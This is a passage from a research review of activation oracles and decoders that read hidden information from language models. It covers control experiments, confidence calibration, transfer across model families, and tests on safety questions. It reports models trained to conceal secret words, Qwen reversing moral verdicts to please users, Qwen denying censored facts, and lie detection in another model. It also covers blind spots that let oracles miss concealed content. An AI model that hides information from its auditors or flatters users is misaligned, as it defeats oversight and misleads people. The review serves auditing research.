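The decoders were evidently guessing from the names rather than reading the target's knowledge. On the original version, the text-only model also got 15% right, although it knew nothing about these people. The decoder's score fell almost to zero once names no longer hinted at the answers. On the shuffled version, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Most of Patchscopes' 12% came from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and the method has many attempts.

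Later results are more favourable, since Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better than untrained models on a shuffled version.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the fantasy facts to the decoder and having it read an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered them. The LatentQA decoder still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, with an average of 27%. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero, which is a little strict because this version had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so picking at random from a known list would be right about one time in ten. The excess over chance, though, can only have come from the decoder's own memory. This also undermines another of their results, in which a decoder that shared the target's training on the fantasy facts averaged 24%, because the decoder could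 have reached that score without using the target's activations.

The near-zero scores could also mean that when the input is only a name, the target's activations contain little of what it has learned. Even a linear classifier did poorly on the fantasy facts. So the study is weaker evidence that decoders cannot read what a target has learned than that they could pass the older tests by guessing, for which the evidence is strong.

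### Removing and swapping the activations

Researchers can narrow down where a decoder's answers come from by changing one part of the set-up at a time. In the simplest control, they remove the activations and ask the same question. A decoder that still scores well must be guessing from the question or from patterns in its training answers. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a decoder that reads several target models learned much of what it needed for classification without activations, but remained much weaker on specific facts.

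This control does not rule out text inversion. Removing the activations also removes Kenji's name, so the score would fall whether the decoder was reading the target's knowledge or only its input text.

A related control trains another decoder on mismatched pairs, such as activations from Kenji's text with an answer about someone else. This decoder can learn which answers are common and how to phrase them, but not how an answer depends on the activations. Its score shows how well an ordinary decoder could do using only that information. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also includes this control.

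Swapping activations after training is a more direct check, because a decoder that uses them should change its answer. One of Bauer and colleagues' tests gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts. If the answers differ, the oracle isn't just recognising those tokens, but it might still be recovering earlier text that differs between the contexts.

A stronger control keeps the entire text the same and changes the target's weights. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to twelve Taboo models, made by fine-tuning four open models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three versions of each model processed the same prompts, which contained none of these words. A verbalizer trained only on the original model then described the activations at each token. The word a version was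 trained to hide appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of the positions, and another version's word appeared at no more than 2.8%.

The text and the verbalizer were the same in all three versions, so text inversion and general knowledge cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that a decoder can read information found only in the target. The control can't distinguish a target that is using the word from one with a constant bias towards it. Minder and colleagues found this kind of bias in many narrowly fine-tuned models.

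Comparing models with different secrets also shows how often a correct answer could be luck. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen models that were hiding a different word. If descriptions of a model that does hide "book" mentioned it 50% of the time, only the 10-point difference would be evidence that the word was read from the activations.

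### Text-only models and linear classifiers

Li and colleagues' text-only baseline shows whether answering a question requires activations. Bauer and colleagues tried a more demanding baseline by training a model on the same task as the oracle but giving it all the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence.

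Even a reliable tie between the oracle and the text-only model would be hard to interpret. The text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the text and might use the same information as the oracle. A tie would mean that someone monitoring the target could use the text-only model instead. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle would still be useful for finding which activation holds a piece of information, or for auditing a different model. The comparison is cleaner when the target has been fine-tuned and the text-only model is a copy of the model before fine-tuning, because that copy does not contain the secret.

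Some researchers treat recovering the text as the goal. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the decoder tries to reconstruct the input, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, uses the reconstruction to answer one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, so the answers are clearly about the text.

A linear classifier trained on labelled activations helps explain a decoder's failures. If the classifier finds the answer and the decoder doesn't, the information was there and the decoder failed to extract it. If both fail, as they mostly did on PersonaQA's invented people, the activations may not hold the answer in an accessible form. Even when the decoder is no more accurate than the classifier, it can answer new questions without new labels. Comparing the two does not rule out text inversion, because the classifier may also rely on traces of the input text.

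Questions with two possible answers need a further precaution, because a decoder may favour one answer whatever the activations contain. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle about the same two options in both orders, "evaluation or deployment" and "deployment or evaluation", and averaged the results in case it favoured the option listed last. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" by default. They recommend computing an AUC from the difference between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", which can reveal information that accuracy misses.

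### How confident an oracle should be

Controls show how reliable a decoder is in general, but an auditor also needs to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so a guess can look the same as a well-founded answer.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence score to an oracle's answer. They tested four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on Taboo models with 20 secret words. For each word, they used 100 prompts to the target model and three ways of asking the oracle, for a total of 6,000 samples per oracle. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt.

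The task has two controls built into it. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The prompts also never contain the secret word, so an oracle that only rebuilds the text gives a wrong answer. These are the five methods:

1. **Stated confidence.** After answering, the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.
2. **Label scoring.** The oracle gets the same question about its confidence, but a program reads off the probability that it assigns to the label "very high".
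3. **Answer probability.** The score is the probability that the oracle assigned to the answer word as it wrote it.
4. **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
5. **Forced choice.** A program computes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words, rescales these to add up to 1, and picks the highest.

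A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence:

error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose half the answers have 90% confidence but are right only 60% of the time, and the other half have 20% confidence and are right 20% of the time. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. An oracle that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence would have an error of zero, but its scores would not help identify the correct answers. The AUC measures how well the scores do this. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the four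 oracles.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number that the oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. One of the Gemma oracles wrote "100" almost every time, and the larger Qwen oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Ordinary chat models also tend to state high confidence. Label scoring asks the oracle the same question and works much better, so the oracle has some information about its own reliability that the number it writes doesn't reflect.

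Forced choice also more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. When the oracles write freely, they often produce general words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the right answer. Limiting the choice to 20 candidates removes this competition. When the free answer named none of the candidates, forced choice found the secret word between a third and a half of the time. The most confident half of its answers were right at least 90% of the time on every oracle.

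An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list of candidates. For open-ended answers without labelled examples, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among 20 answers from the oracle. With some labelled examples, rescaled answer probabilities work about as well and require only one answer.

The study covers only secret words, so it is unclear how well the methods work on questions with longer answers. All four oracles also share one training recipe. The accuracies may be higher than an auditor could expect, because for three of the oracles the researchers chose the layer of the target that gave the best results on this task. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do this. The choice of layer can matter a lot, since the larger Qwen oracle was right only 6% of the time with activations from the middle layer.

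Bauer and colleagues filtered their oracle's answers by agreement. On the Taboo task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it answered once from a single activation. They then took ten samples for each item and kept an answer only if at least 80% of them agreed. This raised the precision, the share of kept answers that were right, to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, while answering every item once would give about 466 right and 534 wrong.

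That trade-off suits an auditor who would follow up each answer by hand, but not one who needs to find every secret. Agreement also measures only how consistent the answers are. If a decoder's pretraining strongly links the name Kenji Tanaka to sushi, it may answer "sushi" ten times out of ten. The filter may therefore work less well on questions about people than on secret words, which seldom have such an obvious wrong answer.

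### Concepts that an oracle fails to report

An oracle can also fail to report something that its input contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from Taboo models instead of from the original model. An oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" became worse at finding that word in particular.

The effect was clearest for models that gave hints freely and had trained only on Taboo conversations. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret were harder for every oracle to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller. Some of the 94% may come from guessing, because some tests used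 activations from the target's own written hints. But guessing from hints can't explain why the other oracles did worse, since every oracle read the same activations.

The missing word had reached the oracle, although the oracle did not output it. A linear classifier trained on the oracle's activations near its last layers could still identify the word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from a group of middle layers, the probability of the right word rose again. A likely explanation is that a model with a secret word carries a trace of it in nearly all its activations, but this trace almost never helped the oracle answer its training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

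The failing oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so repeated sampling may not expose the problem. An auditor can't treat an oracle's failure to find a secret as good evidence that the model has none. A second oracle with different training can help. When Bersia and Gaintseva gave one target both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracles assigned a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher probability to "moon", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

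These experiments cover one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. Training on the original model worked best here, and most oracles are trained that way. But if constant exposure causes the blind spot, these oracles might miss whatever the original model has held from the start. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar pattern when reading weights. Their introspection adapter reported behaviours much less often when the base model already had them. Using several oracles would not solve this problem if they were all trained on versions of the same original model.

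## Transfer of activation decoders to other model families and sizes

Activation Oracles and LatentQA decoders begin as copies of the target model, or of the model it was fine-tuned from, so a decoder for a very large model is also very large. It may also share the target's blind spots, since Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles can learn to ignore what is always present in the activations they train on. A decoder built on a smaller or unrelated model might avoid both problems, but it would first have to learn to interpret another model's activations.

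### Why a decoder fits only one model

As Torrielli and colleagues point out, an Activation Oracle and its target share all their weights except for two LoRA adapters. The target's vectors therefore have the right length for the oracle, and the oracle's layers already use the same directions to represent much the same things. This is still roughly true after light fine-tuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, for example, verbalizers reused on fine-tuned copies of four models reconstructed activations noticeably worse only for the largest model.

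Models from different families often have activation vectors of different lengths. An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one from Qwen3-4B has 2,560, so a program can't insert one model's activations directly into the other.

A decoder built for one model can misread another model's activations even when the vectors have the same length. Suppose two small models each have activations of two numbers. In the first model, the first number measures how formal a text is and the second how angry it is. In the second model, the order is reversed. A calm legal letter might produce (0.9, 0.1) in the first model, which a decoder built for the second would interpret as an angry, informal message. Real models spread each property over many numbers, but the problem is the same, because nothing forces separate training runs to give a direction the same meaning.

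Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured the mismatch by running pairs of models on the same texts and comparing their activations at the same layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B's activations were on average 96.6% similar to those of its close relative Llama-3-8B and 85.3% similar to those of its own chat version. They were 0.1% similar to those of Qwen3-8B, whose vectors are also 4,096 numbers long.

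The simplest remedy is a linear map, a matrix that converts one model's vectors into the other's. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested this by inserting translated activations from Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M while the larger model answered questions that require several facts. The attempt failed, but it covered only one pair of models and one layer, and the larger model was not trained to use the translated vectors.

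### A shared decoder with an adapter for each target

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* presents a more flexible translation method, UAV for short. It puts a trained network, the activation adapter, between the target and the decoder. (This is a separate network, not a LoRA adapter.) The main version reads Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-4B:

1. Llama reads a text of at most 64 tokens, and a program saves a single activation of 4,096 numbers from layer 27.
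2. The activation adapter converts this vector into eight vectors of 2,560 numbers, then uses attention to turn these into 64 soft tokens. A soft token is a vector that enters the decoder where the vector for a word would normally go, but it doesn't correspond to any word.
3. In the first stage of training, Qwen's weights stay fixed. The activation adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which Qwen can reconstruct the text that Llama read. The data for this stage consists of about 469,000 texts.
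4. In the second stage, the activation adapter continues to train together with a LoRA adapter on Qwen. They learn to answer about 950,000 questions on the texts, which another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote along with the answers.

The 64 soft tokens contain 163,840 numbers in total, but they can't hold more information about the text than the 4,096 numbers they came from. They only put that information in a form that Qwen can use.

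The word "universal" refers to reusing the decoder. In the full version of the method, each target gets its own activation adapter and LoRA adapter, so only Qwen's original weights are shared. The researchers also tested adapter-only transfer, which keeps the LoRA adapter learned from one target and trains only a new activation adapter for the next.

Even then, every layer of every new target model needs its own activation adapter, trained on that target's activations. Adapter-only transfer reuses the LoRA adapter, which has about 132 million parameters, and trains a new activation adapter, which is larger at about 241 million.

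### Self-decoding and cross-decoding

The researchers use "self-decoding" for a model decoding its own activations and "cross-decoding" for a different model decoding them. They compared the two on 1,500 questions, of which 700 ask for a fact in the text, 593 for something like its topic or tone, and 207 for its gist. The decoder receives the question and the soft tokens, but not the text.

The main measure is BERTScore, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. It represents the words as vectors from a language model, so synonyms count as similar. If P is the average similarity of each word in the answer to its closest match in the reference, and R is the average similarity of each word in the reference to its closest match in the answer, the score is 2PR/(P + R). With P = 0.5 and R = 0.3, the score is about 0.38, which doesn't mean that 38% of the answers are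 right. Scores can also fall below zero.

The table shows the results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Decoder | Facts | Topic or tone | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UAV self-decoding | 0.421 | 0.356 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, fully trained | 0.402 | 0.353 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapter-only transfer | 0.381 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
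| Llama-3.1-8B, Activation Oracle | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes (untrained) | −0.322 | 0.016 | −0.009 | −0.147 |

With full training, switching to a decoder from another family and half the size lowered the score by only 0.010, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Self-decoding scored higher on just 51.5% of the questions. Nearly all of the drop was on facts, which makes sense if a slightly inaccurate translation preserves a text's subject better than its details.

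Adapter-only transfer lowered the score more, by 0.033 in total. It scored below both the LatentQA decoder and the Activation Oracle, although the paper describes it as competitive with self-decoding methods. It looks better in the other direction, where a LoRA adapter trained while Qwen read Llama's activations scored 0.347 when reused to read Qwen's own, compared with 0.344 for ordinary self-decoding. However, the self-decoding run used an older training recipe and a smaller LoRA adapter, so this near-tie is weak evidence that adapter-only transfer doesn't lower the score.

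### Decoder size and target size

The researchers also used Qwen3-4B to read three other models, with full training for each. It scored 0.354 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B. The highest score was on the largest target, which is more than eight times the decoder's size. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit a large model with a much smaller decoder. But the paper gives no self-decoding score for Yi, so it is unclear how much more a decoder of Yi's own size would have recovered. For Gemma-3-4B, the self-decoding and cross-decoding scores were too close to tell which was better.

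Using a smaller decoder reduced training compute most clearly for Gemma-3-12B. One pass through the data took 7.1 GPU-hours in the first stage and 26.5 in the second when Gemma decoded its own activations, but 2.7 and 11.6 with the smaller Qwen decoder. Part of the reduction comes from storing the activations in advance, so the target model doesn't have to be in memory during training. The validation loss, which measures how poorly a decoder predicts the reference answers, rose from 1.600 to 1.659 with the Qwen decoder. The comparison is approximate because the loss is an average per token, and Gemma and Qwen divide text into tokens differently.

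Larger decoders generally did better on the same target. The next table gives the scores for Qwen decoders of four sizes on Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order.

| Decoder | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.368 | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 | 0.296 |

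The paper's text describes the 8B decoder as worse than the 4B one on every measure of answer quality, but its figures show the 8B decoder ahead on three of the four measures and nearly tied on BERTScore.

The 14B decoder also scored higher than Llama did when decoding itself (0.388 against 0.379), so a more capable decoder can make up for being unrelated to the target. However, a larger model knows more and can more often fill in a missing detail from a partial clue, so the 14B decoder may not have extracted more from the activation. The paper doesn't report how well each size answers without any activations, which would help to separate these explanations.

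*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter decoder on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The decoder describes features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. The researchers trained adapters to convert the smaller models' feature directions into the form the decoder uses. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the large decoder gave better descriptions than a decoder made from the model itself. It brought no improvement for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose own decoder was already better. A larger decoder may thus help mainly when the target model is too weak to serve as a good decoder itself.

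### Transfer of text recovery

The UAV test questions are all about the text the target had just processed. For example, one text says that Bacqueville is a commune in Normandy in northern France, and the question is which country Bacqueville is in. The first stage of training is text inversion by design, and the questions in the second stage can be answered from the text alone. The paper mentions finding concealed information as a possible use, but none of its experiments, including those in the appendix, uses a model with a planted secret or other hidden behaviour.

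Removing parts of the system showed what the activations contribute. Without any training or activations, Qwen answered poorly, and soft tokens from a random adapter didn't help. An adapter with only the first stage of training helped a little. Without its soft tokens, the fully trained decoder did poorly on both gists and facts. It did better on topic or tone, where it could rely on what it had learned about typical answers. Fact questions therefore better test whether it reads the activations.

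Even on facts, the answers are often wrong in detail. The researchers had two language models compare 50 answers of each kind with the source texts. The scores indicate that these answers came from Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, so translation between model families can't explain the errors. For fact questions, the judges found the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details in only 24% to 30%. For gists, the details were at least partly right in 4% to 6%. For a text about Senator Strom Thurmond having won the Democratic primary, the decoder gave his party as Republican.

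Reading hidden behaviour in an unrelated model might be harder still. Neither stage of training rewards the activation adapter for passing on information that isn't in the text, so it could discard traces of the behaviour before they reach the decoder. The decoder also did badly on a kind of question it hadn't trained on. A version trained only on questions about topic, tone and gist scored 0.143 on facts, compared with 0.361 for one trained on all the question types. Questions about a target's goals would differ even more from the training data.

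### Detecting lies in another model

An earlier experiment did test cross-decoding on a model's behaviour. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, trained Microsoft's Phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used example exchanges in the prompt to make Llama behave in a certain way, such as writing negative film reviews. They then saved one token's activations at every fourth layer and substituted them for placeholder tokens in a question to Phi-2, just after its embedding layer.

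The training questions covered sentiment in film reviews, emotion, and language identification. Phi-2 was then tested on whether it could tell when Llama was lying, using 380 questions whose correct answers were given in Llama's prompt. Half of the correct responses were "yes", so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over two runs, Phi-2 scored about 0.2 before training, 0.75 after training on film reviews alone, and 0.5 after training on all three.

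The score of 0.75 is weak evidence that a decoder can detect lying in a model from another family without having trained on lies. The right baseline is chance, 0.5, rather than untrained Phi-2's 0.2, which is probably so low because the model often failed to answer "yes" or "no". Adding training data removed the whole advantage, and Costarelli and colleagues don't know why. They also didn't control for text inversion, so if Llama's prompt contained examples of false answers, Phi-2 could have detected lying by recovering those examples.

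Costarelli and colleagues conclude that their method generalises better than linear classifiers, but report no scores for them. They also do not explain how they fitted Llama's activations into Phi-2, which is the central technical problem in UAV.

### The advantage of explaining one's own computations

The UAV results suggest that an unrelated decoder loses little when the answer is in the text. Li, Guo and colleagues found a larger disadvantage when the questions were about a model's internal workings. They tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

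In the main experiment, the decoder receives a feature direction from Llama-3.1-8B and describes the inputs that activate it. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically written feature descriptions. A language model scores the decoder's answers for 1,550 new features by comparing them with the existing descriptions.

A harder test used whole activations, which the decoders had not trained on and which have no reference descriptions. A separate model used the decoder's description to predict how strongly each token in a text would match the activation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100.

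| Decoder | Similarity to target's activations | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
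| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

A projection is a matrix that converts the target model's vectors into inputs for the decoder. It either starts out random or is first trained to turn the target's activations into the decoder's own activations on the same text.

Qwen was only six points behind Llama on new features, but on whole activations it scored less than half as much as Llama, and worse than Llama did without any training. An unrelated decoder can thus learn its training task fairly well but generalise poorly from it. It also needs more examples. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

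The decoder doesn't have to be the target itself, since Llama-3-8B did just as well. When the feature test was repeated with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 as the decoder and the model itself scored 43.5. Having activations similar to the target's helps, and training can provide part of that advantage. Pre-training the projection raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Qwen's projection started out random, and Li, Guo and colleagues don't report a pre-trained one, so its low scores may reflect the set-up as much as a general difficulty with unrelated models. UAV's first stage serves a similar purpose to this pre-training, and leaving it out lowered all of UAV's scores. That stage may be one reason why the gap between self-decoding and cross-decoding was so much smaller for UAV. Another may be that UAV was trained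 and tested on the same kind of activation.

In a second task, the decoder predicts the effect of patching. The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The decoder receives the text and the new activations, and predicts whether the target's answer changes and, if so, to what. Each row gives the share of fully correct predictions.

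| Target | Decoding itself | Decoding itself, activation removed | Decoded by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even when only the other model was given the activation. So most of the advantage doesn't come from reading activations. A copy of the target probably has an advantage because it tends to give the same answers as the target to the same text.

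A third task involves no activations. The decoder sees a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicts how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed. With Qwen as the target, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%, a much wider gap than in patching. With Llama as the target, Llama was right 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%.

Other researchers disagree about whether models have such an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how each of them behaves, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain itself did better than a second model trained to explain it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's written explanation of its answer helped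 others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

The decoder's general ability may matter as much as its relation to the target. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in one task. An auditor choosing between a copy of a weak target and a stronger unrelated model would therefore need to test both. The better choice could depend on whether the auditor wants to predict the target's behaviour or interpret a particular activation.

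## Use of activation decoders on safety questions

Secret words and invented biographies are convenient tests because researchers know the right answers. In practice, an auditor is more likely to ask whether a model changed its answer to please the user, why it abandoned a line of reasoning, or whether it suspects it is being tested. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released on these kinds of questions. The oracles read activations from ordinary Qwen3 models without planted secrets, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version.

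Many of the answers were too vague to be useful. The researchers asked about the target's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a Claude Opus model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic. A typical answer was that the target was uncertain about its initial calculation, which fits almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers could be badly wrong. On a problem about how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the target was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

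### Three tasks that recovered text cannot solve

An oracle can often answer a question by recovering the text around an activation, so Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks in which this text does not contain the answer.

In the first, the target had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the target's answer. The oracle named 10 or 12 for almost every problem, whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138. The target may not have worked out a number like −8,369 before it began to write, which could explain some of the failures, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues did not rigorously check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, so the oracle may have some ability that its written answers don't show.

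The second task concerned sycophancy, the habit of changing an answer to suit the user. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 everyday moral dilemmas on which Qwen reliably reversed its verdict when the prompt hinted at the user's opinion. Qwen then justified the user's side in its chain of thought without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished sycophantic responses from the others with an AUC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole response. It predicted which of two verdicts Qwen would give with an AUC of 0.55 when given activations from just before the answer. The researchers describe the test set as 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without, which is probably too few to show that either figure is better than chance.

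A classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training examples. The paper also describes the sycophantic responses as ending in one verdict and the rest in the other, so the classifier may simply have recognised the verdict.

For the third task, they wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. A complete problem might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while its partner gives only the floor area. They then found 54 neutral phrases in the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations on those phrases.

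| Problem | Phrase that the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | from the reasoning on the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | from the reasoning on the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the reasoning on the complete problem | 57% |

In the first and third rows, the oracle read activations on identical words, but the target lacked a fact only in the third. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. Its verdicts changed much more between the second and third rows, where the problem was incomplete both times but the words differed. It evidently relied on the words more than on the target's state. According to the detailed results, it also never identified the missing fact, though the summary counts one success. The experiment doesn't show whether activations on such bland phrases represent the gap at all. A trained classifier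 could have helped to settle this.

### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping to recheck or abandon what they have just written. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 such moments from arithmetic problems where the preceding text did not make the reason for backtracking obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around each moment and answered questions about what the target model was missing, unsure of or considering.

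About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

They then took 15 cases where the oracle had been right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a different reason. They didn't change the words whose activations the oracle read. In one case, the target had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to digits, but the words "units digit" came just before the activations it read.

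The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of the 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword from the text immediately before. It kept its old answer in five cases and gave a wrong new one in two. The activations clearly affected the eight correct answers, since the words the oracle was reading had not changed. But an auditor could have got the same information by reading the transcript.

### Censored topics and the oracle's own knowledge

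Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects, and Qwen will deny or refuse to discuss facts it has learned. Jakkli and colleagues asked Qwen about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding information.

The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it has the same factual knowledge as the target. Over the three topics, it detected censorship in 5 of 9 answers with activations and 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in 5 of 9. Nine answers are too few to rank the three methods, but there is no sign that the activations helped. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that oracle training, which includes many questions about hidden instructions, partly undoes the oracle's own censorship. An auditor could mistake the effect of this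 training for a discovery about the target.

### Where the oracles showed some signal

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When Jakkli and colleagues offered four possible reasons for a backtrack, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. With only 15 questions, the difference is about three answers. The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in the chain of thought better than a language model given the same words. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 against the language model's 0.20 for earlier tokens, and 0.38 against 0.30 for later ones.

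In the most striking success, the researchers steered the target by adding a direction associated with pirates to its activations, weakly enough that its reply about its day looked normal. A language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described thoughts about "the mysteries of the sea". Steering about three times as strong made the target write like a pirate. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave a similar constant bias in a model's activations, which may be why oracles do better on planted secrets than on ordinary reasoning.

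### The reply about measurement

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of these tests underestimated the oracles. They point first to the Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "No". Suppose an oracle's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −1 for every sycophantic response and −3 for every other response. It answers "No" every time, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 0.50, but its AUC is 1.0 because the scores separate the two groups perfectly. On Bauer and colleagues' own sycophancy task, Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

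They therefore attribute the near-chance result on sycophancy largely to calibration. This explanation is incomplete as it stands, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs. The same bias would have affected the AUCs if they were computed from written answers, but Jakkli and colleagues do not describe the calculation.

Second, the oracle does better when it reads more activations. On a backtracking task with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with one activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It needed about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. Jakkli and colleagues had used only a handful of tokens, so their 5% probably understates what an oracle can do. Still, 2.10 is a low score, and a longer window also makes the text easier to recover from the activations,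 so the oracle may be relying on that text. The comparison with Qwen doesn't rule this out, because the oracle had been trained to answer questions of this general kind and Qwen had not.

The reply addresses two measurement problems but does not answer most of the other objections. Retraining reduced vagueness and false details, but Bauer and colleagues report that their own oracles still frequently invent details. They did not repeat the experiment on censored topics. They made the arithmetic and missing-information tasks part of their benchmark and did not dispute the results. They also accept that in many settings, though not all, an auditor could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought. They expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

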